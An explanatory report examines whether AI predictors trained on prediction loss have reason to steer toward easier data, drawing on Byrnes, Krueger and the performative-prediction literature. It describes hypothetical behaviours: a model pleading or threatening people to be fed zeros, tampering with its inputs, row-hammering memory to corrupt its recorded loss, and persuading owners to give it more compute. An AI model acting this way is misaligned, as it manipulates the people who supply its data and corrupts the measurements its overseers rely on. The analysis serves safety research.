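# Do self-supervised predictors have a reason to seek more predictable data?

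## What is a self-supervised predictor, and why might it want easy data?

Self-supervised learning is a way of training a machine-learning model on unlabelled data. A program hides part of a text, image or recording, the model guesses the hidden part from what remains, and the program compares the guess with what it hid. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in this way, by having them guess words in enormous collections of text. They then usually train the models further by other methods, such as rewarding answers that people like. In this report, a *self-supervised predictor* is a model trained only by guessing hidden parts of its data.

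Some data are much easier to predict than others. If training pushes a model towards low error, could the model come to make its own data more predictable, either by persuading people to supply predictable files or by tampering with the files itself? The question matters because a pure predictor looks like one of the safer kinds of powerful AI. It answers questions about the world and has no evident reason to change it. If prediction itself gave it such a reason, it would seem much less safe.

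### How a predictor learns

In masked prediction, the training program hides a piece anywhere in the data and the model guesses it, such as the missing word in "she put the kettle on to make some ___ for the guests". In next-word prediction, the model guesses each word from only the text before it. Guessing well in either case requires some understanding of whatever produced the data. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes (2019) gives the example of a film of a falling rock, where a model can guess the picture a few seconds ahead only if it predicts that the rock stops when it reaches the ground. Self-supervised learning is also used on data other than text. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict how an environment changes, describes it as the dominant way to train such systems.

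The model's guess takes the form of probabilities. It gives every word in its vocabulary a share, and the shares add up to 1. The *loss*, the number that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the share that went to the correct word:

loss = −log₂(probability given to the right answer)

A model that assigns the right answer probability 1 has a loss of 0. The loss is 1 bit at probability 1/2, 2 bits at 1/4, and about 6.6 bits at 1/100, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer has a very high loss.

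Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. The model's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each example, the training program works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the loss, then makes that change. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, compare this to a hiker in a canyon who looks for the steepest way down and takes a step.

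Their worked example is a tiny model that guesses whether a review is positive. People supply the labels here, but the update uses the same arithmetic when the right answer is a hidden word. The review contains 3 positive words and 2 negative ones, and the correct answer is "positive". The model has one weight for each count plus a constant, all starting at 0, so it first gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. The gradient for each weight is this error, −0.5, times the input, which gives −1.5 for positive words, −1.0 for negative words and −0.5 for the constant. The program multiplies these by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the results from the weights, which become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. On the same review, the model would now give "positive" a probability of about 0.67, and its loss would fall from 1 bit to 0.58. The weight on negative words also rose, although negative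 words generally suggest a negative review. Only other reviews can correct this, because the step used only this one.

### The file of zeros

How low the loss can go depends on the data as well as the model. Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A model that says 50/50 pays 1 bit per toss. A model that has learned the true odds pays 0.47 bits on average, and no amount of further learning will improve on that. Information theory splits the average loss the same way for any data:

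average loss = H(data) + D(data ‖ model)

The divergence D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and learning can push it towards zero. The entropy H is the randomness left in the data given what the model can see, and it changes only if the data change.

Loss is far lower on very predictable data than on random data. The best possible model has an average loss of 1 bit on each fair random bit, so its loss on a file of a million random bits is a million bits. On a file of a million zeros, a model that has learned the pattern and gives each next zero a probability of 99.9999% has a total loss of about 1.4 bits.

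Byrnes imagined a reader worrying that a system that optimises its ability to predict masked bits will "manipulate us, or threaten us, or hack itself" to get files of all zeros. The worry can be made stronger. As a predictor improves, D shrinks, until nearly all the remaining loss is entropy, which only different data can remove. To improve, the predictor also needs better models of people and computers, since they produce the data. Good enough models would cover how people respond to threats and how files get overwritten. So the predictor would learn how to get easier data at about the time it has little left to gain from better predictions of the data it is given.

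A bad prediction can reduce a system's expected total loss even if it has only a small chance of making later data easier to predict. In his follow-up post, *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes imagines a system that, instead of making a sensible guess, outputs a plea saying that it is trapped in a GPU (the chip it runs on) and will be tortured unless someone feeds it zeros. The plea is a terrible guess at what the file contains. Suppose it adds 300 bits of loss compared with an honest guess, the rest of the file is a million random bits, and the plea has one chance in a thousand of working. The expected reduction in later loss is about 1,000 bits, more than three times the loss the plea adds.

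Ring and Orseau had already formalised a version of this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their prediction-seeking agent is an idealised planner modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. It earns a point for each input it predicts correctly and picks the action with the highest expected total of future points. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world to represent any means of altering one's own inputs. The agent can program this box as it likes. They argue that once the agent believes the box exists, it will program the box to emit a predictable sequence, blocking the real observations, which might have caused errors.

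The conclusion is hard to avoid, mainly because Ring and Orseau defined the agent as a planner that aims to make correct predictions in the future. Nobody defines a language model that way. Developers choose a loss and run gradient descent, and whether this produces such a planner is the point in dispute.

The view that a trained model seeks low prediction error still has defenders. *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, an essay written in the MATS research training programme, argues for viewing language models this way, with their outputs as actions that close a loop between the model and its environment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that is indifferent to what its predictions cause. It discusses the natural objection that a capable system trained to minimise prediction error "might learn to influence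 the world it is meant to model".

### Where easier data could come from

*Steering* means doing something because it makes the model's later inputs easier to predict. Manipulating, threatening and hacking are all forms of steering, but they work through different channels. A milder form, which the all-zeros story leaves out, works through another channel.

A mild way for a predictor to get easier data is to influence which texts it is trained on. In another example from Byrnes's follow-up, researchers ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___" and then train it further on journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose that papers on pyrite tend to be confusing and papers on hematite clear. Then answering "hematite" leads to training data that is easier to predict. The articles are genuine and unaltered, and the answer only determines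 which ones the system is trained on next.

A system might also change the people, or the part of the world, that its data come from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who the users are or what they like, for instance with inflammatory stories that attract people with extreme views and put moderates off. Krueger and colleagues call any change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour an *auto-induced distributional shift*. They don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. For example, a collision alarm that works will make the crashes it warns of rarer, as intended. Threats and manipulation aimed at the people who supply the data also count. All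 these ways of changing the data require an output that reaches people and enough time for their changed behaviour to appear in the data.

Corrupting the stored record requires no audience and no change in the outside world. In the delusion box, for example, events go on as before, and only the inputs that should reflect them are false. The system does need access to the storage or the sensors, but that access could be very indirect. Byrnes imagines a system that works out that thinking about a certain type of zebra makes its memory chips emit radio signals that eventually alter its inputs.

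A precaution against one of these can leave the others possible. Fixing the list of articles before training prevents the predictor from choosing between pyrite and hematite, but it doesn't protect the disk that stores the articles. Even a well-protected disk will store whatever a manipulated public writes.

### Would it help, would training teach it, would the model do it?

Saying that a predictor "optimises prediction" may mean that engineers score it by its loss, that training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, or that the finished model chooses its outputs in order to keep its future loss low. The all-zeros worry depends on the claim about the finished model, but it is persuasive mostly because the claim about scoring is obviously true. Krueger and colleagues provide terms that distinguish these claims.

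They call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The arithmetic above shows that steering would lower the loss for any system that can affect its later data, provided those data count towards the total, so the incentive to steer is present for such a system.

An incentive to steer can exist even if training doesn't reward steering. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the incentivised behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is *hidden*. For example, a model would score better on its final test if it had fitted itself to the test answers, but this incentive stays hidden because developers keep the test set out of training. Similarly, a recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are easier to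 predict than others, but the incentive can stay hidden if the algorithm never sees how its recommendations change the audience. Changing the training method can reveal it, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' experiments when they used a process that compared several learners and copied the best ones.

An incentive is *pursued* when the trained model performs the incentivised behaviour. A revealed incentive may go unpursued because the behaviour is too hard to learn, or because another way of improving the score works better. Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally, so a model could steer even if nothing in its training rewarded steering.

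Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. Arithmetic can show that an incentive is present. Finding out whether it is revealed requires going through the training procedure and checking what each update depends on. Watching the model shows only whether it pursues the incentive in the situations tested. Even if a model never steers in tests, its training method might still teach steering, since the failure to steer may come from limited capacity, too little training or luck.

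Byrnes took up the question because he hoped that a very capable AI, built entirely by self-supervised learning, could serve as a safe *oracle*, a system that answers questions and takes no other action. By "safe" he meant only that the system would not use its knowledge of the world to plan towards real-world consequences. In reply to the all-zeros worry, he argued that if developers fix the data and their order in advance, training by gradient descent does not encourage steering. Within weeks he had doubts about the trained model. In the follow-up he argued that a predictor that interacts with the source of its data might still choose manipulative outputs, as a side effect of the same search for patterns that makes it good at predicting.

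## Why does training on fixed data not reward steering?

Byrnes's reply to the all-zeros worry starts from what gradient descent does with a mistake. When the model guesses badly, he writes in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, training edits it so that the new version would have been likelier to get that particular item right. Easier files later on are irrelevant to that edit. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

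1. Before training starts, developers settle which data the model will see, which parts the program will hide, and in what order.
2. After each guess, gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that would have made the right answer to that item more probable.
3. No setting of the weights alters which item comes next or what it contains.
4. Therefore no update favours a set of weights because it makes later items easier. Steering earns no gradient.
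5. Therefore, if a steering habit appears by accident, later updates do not reinforce it for steering.

None of the premises in the list depends on how capable the model is, so the reply covers a model of any ability as long as they hold, even though the worry grows as models improve. The weakest premise is that no setting of the weights alters the data. For it to hold, the developers must plan to train on fixed data and the model must be unable to change the stored files.

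### The missing term in the gradient

A little calculus makes the argument exact. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, x for the visible part of an item and y for the hidden part. In these symbols, the loss on one item is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log₂ p(y | x; θ)

and training tries to lower its average over the data:

L(θ) = Σ D(x, y) · ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here D(x, y) is the fraction of the training data that consists of that item. When the data are fixed, D is a table of constants and θ does not appear in it, so the gradient is

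∇L(θ) = Σ D(x, y) · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y)

Every term concerns how well the model guesses an item that is already in the data. Now suppose that the weights could influence the mix of items, so that D depends on θ. The product rule adds a second sum:

∇L(θ) = Σ D(x, y; θ) · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y) + Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) · ∇D(x, y; θ)

A downhill step along the second sum makes high-loss items rarer and low-loss items more common, which is steering. With fixed data, ∇D is zero, so this sum is zero too. In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from a few items at a time, which makes single updates noisy, but the noise depends on which items came up and is not biased towards steering.

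A comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the senses in which language models do and don't look ahead, gives a small example of how much difference the second sum can make. A model reads x, guesses a value z₁, then sees the true z₁ and guesses a second value z₂. In the training data, z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but it is hard to predict when z₁ is 1. One might expect the model to guess 0 for z₁ too often, to get the easy version of z₂.

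A made-up example shows why training on fixed data doesn't reward steering. Suppose z₁ is 0 in half the examples and 1 in the rest, x doesn't indicate which, and z₂ adds 4 bits of loss when z₁ is 1 and none when it is 0. A model that gives each value of z₁ a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit on z₁ and 2 bits on z₂, or 3 in total. If it gives 0 a probability of 0.9 instead, its average loss on z₁ rises to 1.74 bits. Its loss on z₂ stays at 2 because the true z₁ in the file hasn't changed, so the total is 3.74. But if the prediction could influence the world, so that z₁ was 0 nine times in ten, the average loss would be only 0.47 bits on z₁ and 0.4 on z₂. The same bias that training on the stored file penalises would then reduce the total loss from 3 bits to 0.87.

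The same reasoning applies to language models. When people use a model to generate text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it could make the next words easier to predict by repeating itself. During pretraining, however, the program always supplies the true previous words, whatever the model guessed. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind" because the data do not depend on what the model does. Pretraining therefore doesn't reward a model for falling into a loop when it generates text, but it doesn't directly correct this behavior either.

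### Preparing for later words

Training on fixed text does reward one kind of looking ahead, which is easy to confuse with steering. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, reuses computations from earlier words when it predicts later ones. The gradient from a later prediction therefore also adjusts the earlier computations, making them more useful for that prediction. For example, after the words "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, though the next word is probably "is". A model with limited capacity may give up a little accuracy on the next word to predict later words better.

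The essay's author and colleagues tested how much this preparation matters by blocking the gradients that reward it. They trained four ordinary transformers and four with those gradients blocked, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Blocking did little harm to the smallest models and more to the larger ones. The author calls the experiments preliminary and gives no figures, so the results are only weak evidence that larger models do more of this preparation.

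Preparing for later words doesn't change the text. It helps the model predict a sentence that is already fixed, whereas steering would aim to produce a different sentence. In the equations, preparation is part of the first sum, since it lowers the loss on items whose frequency stays the same. So finding that a model computes information about later words is not evidence that it steers.

### Where "backwards-facing" comes from

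Byrnes describes the pressure from gradient descent as "backwards-facing", a term he took from Stuart Armstrong's work on oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that most oracles would be motivated to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. An oracle would naturally have this motive if it were an agent that chose each answer for the reward it would bring. To prevent this, Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual" oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, then asked him why the oracle should be given a reward to pursue at all, when ordinary machine learning just fits a function to past data.

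Armstrong answered in a post that set the two designs side by side. In simplified form, the forward-looking oracle picks an answer z for the next question by minimising

the expected value of (z − next outcome)², given everything seen so far

The backward-facing oracle instead picks a function h by minimising

Σ (h(past question) − past outcome)² + a penalty for overfitting

and then outputs whatever h gives for the next question. The forward-looking oracle selects the answer itself for its expected error. If the outcome depends on the answer, an answer that brings about its own fulfilment does well. The backward-facing oracle selects among functions by their fit to outcomes that are already in.

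Training a predictor on past outcomes isn't enough to prevent steering if people read its answers and act on them, because their reactions then become part of the "past outcomes" in the next round. Armstrong found that a "backward-facing" oracle could still drift towards self-confirming answers in this way, though he later marked his post as superseded. Byrnes borrowed the term for a situation in which the answers don't affect later training data, which prevents this drift.

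Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, wrote the independence down as a condition. Take any history of observations and any two predictions, p and p′, that the oracle might make next. If the system erases the prediction before anyone sees it, then

P(next observation | history, erasure, p) = P(next observation | history, erasure, p′)

Armstrong's design has to erase some of the oracle's outputs and prevent leaks so that the next observation has the same probability whatever the oracle predicted. A text finished before training began meets this condition without any erasure, as long as nothing the model does can alter the stored copy.

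### Guessing what is already settled

In 2021 Byrnes introduced another word, *postdiction*, for part of the same idea. It means guessing something that is already settled when the guess is made. When GPT-3, an early large language model, guessed the next word of a stored web page during training, someone had probably written that word years before. The program hid the word from GPT-3, but no guess could change it.

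Learning from real predictions differs from learning by postdiction, and Byrnes illustrates this with a late train. A passenger boards at 8:00 on a train due at 9:00 and predicts that it will arrive early. It arrives at 9:15. To learn from the prediction, the passenger has to recall what they knew at 8:00 and ask what they should have concluded then. Between 8:00 and 9:15 the outcome was still open. A private hunch wouldn't affect the arrival time, but a forecast that reached the driver or the signallers might. A learner corrected on such forecasts could discover which ones tend to come true because somebody heard them. In postdiction, the outcome is already fixed when the guess is made, so the guess can't influence it.

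Steering depends on whether a guess can influence the data, though timing is a convenient sign of safety. Forecasting next year's eclipses is harmless in this respect because no forecast moves the moon. Postdiction, or predicting data that already exists, doesn't by itself rule out steering. In Byrnes's solar-cell example, the system guesses hidden words in existing journal articles, but its answer determines which articles it trains on next. Postdiction keeps a guess from influencing its own right answer, but developers must also fix the selection and order of the data to keep it from influencing the next item.

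A model trained only on settled outcomes can still learn to predict the future. Byrnes points out that repeatedly correcting a model on what has just happened gradually makes it good at forecasting, because what it learns about how events unfold also applies to later events.

### Which precautions the argument depends on

Byrnes proposed four constraints for building his safe oracle, some of which he thought were probably stricter than necessary. The fixed-data argument uses only part of one of them. (AGI, in the table, is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

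| Constraint | Its part in the fixed-data argument |
|---|---|
| Use the system only to answer questions, with no other actions | None. It limits the damage if the model steers for some other reason |
| Ask only counterfactual questions that leave the system itself out, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in a world without AGI | None. It guards against self-fulfilling answers |
| Fix the data, the hidden parts and their order before training; lock the model afterwards; allow no follow-up questions, data requests or simulations | Fixing the data is the central premise. Locking the model extends the result to the period of use, since a model that no longer updates cannot learn from what its answers bring about |
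| Build a wrapper around the existing guess-the-hidden-part interface instead of a new interface | None directly. But if developers trained a new interface on the effects of its answers, they would create a new reward |

The conclusion that pretraining on stored text does not reward steering therefore applies to many systems that don't meet most of Byrnes's constraints. One example is the pretraining of a chatbot, even if the chatbot later browses the web and acts on people's behalf. The conclusion doesn't cover that later use if developers keep training the model on data from it.

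### A model that corrupts its own score

The weakest premise would fail if some settings of the weights interfered with the computer. Byrnes's example is row-hammering, which means accessing rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A model whose computations happened to have this effect could overwrite the number that records its loss. It would then seem to predict perfectly, so one might expect training to favour it.

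Whether training rewards corrupting the machine depends on how the training program computes the gradient. Let f(θ) be the loss the program is meant to compute for weights θ, and F(θ) the number that ends up in memory. The two are equal for ordinary weights but differ where running the model corrupts the machine. Neural networks learn by *backpropagation*, which applies the rules of calculus to each intended operation in the program, working back from the loss to the weights. Row-hammering, which flips bits in memory, isn't one of those operations, so backpropagation computes ∇f, which doesn't account for the extra bits that a change in the weights would flip.

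Numerical differentiation changes a weight by a tiny amount, runs the model again and checks whether the loss on the recorded data went down. Trial and error tries variations and keeps those that score best on the recorded data. Both methods follow F.

A toy model with a single weight θ shows the difference between backpropagation and numerical differentiation. Let the intended loss be f(θ) = (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Suppose that above θ = 3, running the model corrupts memory, and the recorded loss becomes F(θ) = 4 − 2(θ − 3), which falls to 0 at θ = 5. An unlucky update leaves the weight at 3.2, where the intended loss is 4.84 and the recorded loss is 3.6. Backpropagation computes the slope of the intended loss, which is 4.4, and lowers the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2.76, outside the corrupting region. Numerical differentiation compares the recorded losses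 at 3.2 and 3.20001 and raises the weight, because the recorded loss is lower at 3.20001. If this continues, the weight reaches 5, where the recorded loss is 0 and the intended loss is 16.

Developers have a strong practical reason to use backpropagation anyway. For a model with a million weights, numerical differentiation takes 1,000,001 forward passes to produce one gradient, while backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

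This protection can fail if bit flips scramble the gradient calculation itself, since the update would then follow neither f nor F. Byrnes grants this, but he argues that training would not usually lock in such damage and refine it into more controlled versions of the same trick, as trial and error would. His point also covers a model that overwrites the stored data. If the model filled the disk with zeros, backpropagation would teach it to predict zeros but not to write them to disk, because backpropagation treats each right answer as a constant, wherever it came from.

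Training does reward a model for exploiting leaks. Byrnes imagines a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. A model with access to the timing would learn to use it, because it would improve the model's guess about the bit. This is a kind of cheating, but it doesn't change the data, and Byrnes expected ordinary security measures to deal with it.

### Gaining influence to lower the loss

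In an online discussion about how capable language models could become, one participant objected that a sufficiently creative and powerful model could use its outputs to persuade people to train it with more computing power and data. This would lower its loss, the participant argued, so the model has every incentive to seek power in this way. The participant compared language models to recommender systems, which can also do better by making their users easier to predict, but acknowledged that there was little real-world evidence of recommenders doing so. A study of YouTube had found no spiral into radical content, although the researchers had not logged in, which may have reduced the personalisation.

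The reply was that a language model's guesses during pretraining do not affect the text it receives later. The model cannot control the text at that stage, so training cannot have selected for controlling it.

This answers the comparison with recommenders. If developers train a recommender on the later clicks of users it has changed, its outputs have influenced its data, so D depends on θ, which is not the case for a language model trained on a fixed archive. The same reasoning applies to the extra computing power. Even if a model persuaded its owners to do a bigger training run, and that run produced a much lower loss, the updates that shaped the model would already have happened, each in response to a guess about a stored word. The later success would not strengthen those updates.

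The reply is less convincing as a prediction of how models will behave. The participant who gave it concluded that we shouldn't expect a language model to steer toward predictable data, since nothing selected it to. But the objector had imagined a model that could think of the plan and carry it out, and pretraining does build the knowledge this would take, because the training data is full of people persuading one another and acquiring resources. Pretraining on fixed data doesn't reward a model for using that knowledge to make later text easier to predict, though the model could still come to use it for some other reason.

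### What happens to a stray habit

Byrnes went further and claimed that if a system happened to learn a strategy for getting files that are easier to predict, later gradient steps "would be just as likely to randomly discard it again". Whether that is right depends on how much the strategy reduces the model's accuracy.

Many forms of steering would make a model's predictions worse. Suppose a model habitually puts a share s of its probability on a request for zeros, in a data set where that request is never what comes next. Every correct answer then gets only 1 − s of the probability it would otherwise have had, which adds −log₂(1 − s) bits to the loss. That is one bit per prediction if s is a half, and 0.15 bits if s is a tenth. Gradient descent will remove this habit, so it has much less than a 50% chance of surviving training.

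The comment that supplied the z₁ and z₂ example gives another, in which a model must output the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. The part that produces the second answer is too small to compute 89 from scratch, but it could add 55 and the 9th number, 34, if it had both. So the first part might encode the 34 in its decimals and answer 55.0000000000034. On fixed data this doesn't help, because the program passes the true 55 to the second part instead of the model's answer. The decimals only make the first answer wrong, so training removes them.

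The pressure weakens as a habit gets rarer, though. Giving a plea one millionth of the probability adds about 1.4 millionths of a bit to the loss per guess, which will hardly affect training. A habit that appears only in circumstances missing from the training data adds nothing to the loss, so its gradient is zero and doesn't change the weights. Such a habit might wear away as other updates change the weights it shares, or it might last until the end of training. Byrnes's even odds don't follow from the argument in this case. Freezing the model after training stops it from learning to steer during use, but would also preserve any such habit that had survived.

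Training could also strengthen steering as a side effect of teaching a useful skill. To predict how a manipulative person writes, a model needs some grasp of manipulation, and gradient descent will strengthen that grasp because it improves the predictions. If the same mechanisms sometimes produced steering, training would strengthen them without ever rewarding steering for its effect on later data. A similar possibility made Byrnes doubt his own argument.

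In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to steer stays hidden from the learner when the data are fixed. Gradient descent never favors one set of weights over another for the lower loss that easier data would bring. This describes what training rewards and doesn't settle how a trained model will behave.

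## What changes when predictions influence later data?

Once a model's outputs affect the data developers later use to test or train it, the part of the gradient that rewards steering is no longer zero. Ordinary training still doesn't teach steering, because the training program never calculates that part.

Researchers call forecasts that influence what they forecast *performative predictions*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world by being spoken. It describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, deploy it, and face data that have shifted in response. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

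A deployed model both makes guesses and helps to produce the data. Let L(a, b) be the average loss of a model with weights a on the data that appear after developers deploy a model with weights b. A model that faces its own data has the loss L(θ, θ), and its gradient is

∇L(θ, θ) = ∂L/∂a + ∂L/∂b, with both derivatives taken at a = b = θ

These are the two sums from the product rule earlier. The derivative with respect to a is the *prediction term*, which accounts for changes in the guesses. The derivative with respect to b is the *influence term*, which accounts for changes in the data.

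*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses this split to explain why ordinary retraining leaves out the influence term. After each deployment, developers collect a sample of the new data, and the program averages the gradient of the loss over that sample to estimate the prediction term. Estimating the influence term would also require information about what data a slightly different model would have produced, which the sample doesn't contain.

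### A forecast that helps to cause a shortage

Suppose an agency publishes a probability p that petrol will run short next month. Drivers who read the forecast fill their tanks, so the true probability of a shortage is

q = 0.3 + 0.5p

A forecast of 0 leads to a shortage 30% of the time, and a forecast of 1 leads to one 80% of the time. The loss is the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average it comes to

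q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = 0.3 − 0.1p

An ordinary update treats the outcome as given. Its gradient is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − q), or p − 0.6, so the forecast rises when it is below 0.6 and falls when it is above. If the agency starts with a forecast of 0.2 and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the shortage rate that forecast produced, the forecast moves to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and eventually settles at 0.6. It is then accurate, with an average loss of 0.24.

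But the average loss, 0.3 − 0.1p, keeps falling as p rises. An agency that took its own influence into account would forecast a shortage with certainty and get a loss of 0.20. Its forecast would be wrong, since the true probability would be only 0.8. Splitting the loss into inaccuracy and leftover randomness shows where the gain comes from:

| | Forecast p | True probability q | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Randomness q(1 − q) | Average loss |
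|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Full optimisation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Full optimisation adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of randomness, so the total loss falls. This steering makes shortages more common. It comes from the influence term, 0.5 − p, which combines with the prediction term, p − 0.6, to give the loss a constant slope of −0.1. At p = 0.6 the prediction term is zero, so an agency that follows only that term has no reason to change its forecast.

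### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues named the two end points. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model itself would produce. In symbols,

stable: θ minimises L(a, θ) over all a

optimal: θ minimises L(a, a) over all a

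In the petrol example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. A stable model is a *fixed point* of retraining. It may have a higher loss than some other model, but changing its guesses would not reduce its loss on the data that results from its current guesses.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and partly on the model's forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures the model's influence. With squared error, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the two are equal when the model has no influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable model forecasts 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 0.83, while the true probability is 0.77.

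Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise, much as drivers might avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there. Each retrained forecast then reverses the last one, giving 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. They proved that retraining does converge if the data change slowly enough as the model changes and the loss is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped. Under a related condition on the loss, every stable model is also close to every optimal one when the model's influence on the data is weak, so a model that steered its data perfectly would differ little from one that never steered. Neural networks generally don't have losses that are bowl-shaped in their weights, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

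Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. In the simplest version, the average outcome is s + βf, where f is the model's prediction, β is its influence, and s is the part of the outcome that the prediction can't affect. Each round of retraining replaces f with s + βf. If β is between −1 and 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − β), which for the petrol forecast is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6 again. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. Then s is a tenth of the quality and β is 0.9, so the prediction settles at the quality itself, although each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

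When β is greater than 1, plain retraining diverges. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions prevents this and keeps predictions proportional to s. So even when a model strongly influences its data, retraining need not make it steer that data.

### Training methods that do reward influence

Developers who want the optimal model need to estimate the influence term. Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called performative gradient descent. It starts with several rounds of ordinary retraining and records each model's weights and a summary of the data that followed, such as their average. From these records it estimates how the summary changes when the weights change. It then uses an assumed formula for the data to calculate how that change would affect the loss, and adds the result to the ordinary gradient.

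In one of their test problems, ordinary gradient descent settles at twice the optimal value, while the new algorithm finds the optimum. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), the same researchers extended the method to populations that take time to respond.

These algorithms need extra information to calculate the influence term. The original version compares at least as many past models as the current model has weights. That is practical for a small credit-scoring model, but nobody could deploy a billion versions of a language model to take one training step. Developers are unlikely to add this kind of calculation to a training program by accident.

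Other methods reward influence without calculating it explicitly. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson explain the difference using the *stop-gradient*, an operation in machine-learning software that tells the program to treat a quantity as a constant when it works out an update. Ordinary training on one outcome at a time behaves as if a stop-gradient were applied to the outcome. Policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, don't treat the outcome as a constant, because they try outputs at random and make those that scored well more likely. Neither does Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible output and picks the highest.

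Suppose the petrol agency randomly alternates between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 and records its losses. The average loss is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.23 for the second, so the agency moves towards 0.7. If it keeps experimenting, its forecast reaches 1. It needs no theory of how drivers respond, and like the ordinary learner it sees only forecasts and outcomes. But it judges a forecast by the loss that followed, whereas the ordinary learner looks for the forecast that would have suited the outcome that occurred. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) names population-based training, which copies the best performers among several learners, as another process that could make a predictor exploit its influence.

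### Can a better scoring rule keep forecasts honest?

One might try to stop full optimisation from rewarding false forecasts by changing the reward formula. Forecasters have long used *proper scoring rules*, under which reporting one's true beliefs gives the best expected score. Squared error and the logarithmic loss of language models are both proper. But this guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

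*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that without this assumption, proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allows the outcome to depend on the forecast in almost any way. In that paper, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so an honest forecast is a fixed point. The forecaster knows how its forecast affects the outcome and picks the forecast with the best expected score.

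They proved that such a forecaster is almost never honest. For every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the true belief gets the best score, there are cases in which only one forecast is honest and another scores better. If one draws the relation between forecast and outcome at random from a smooth range of possibilities, the probability is zero that any non-extreme forecast is both honest and optimal. The petrol example shows why. An honest forecast makes the prediction term zero, so it can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero there. The honest forecast is 0.6, but the influence term is zero at 0.5, so the honest forecast is not optimal.

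Under squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the true probability can't exceed the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. For the petrol agency, the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the honest forecast. These are toy examples, and nobody has shown that real forecasts have influence of this kind or strength.

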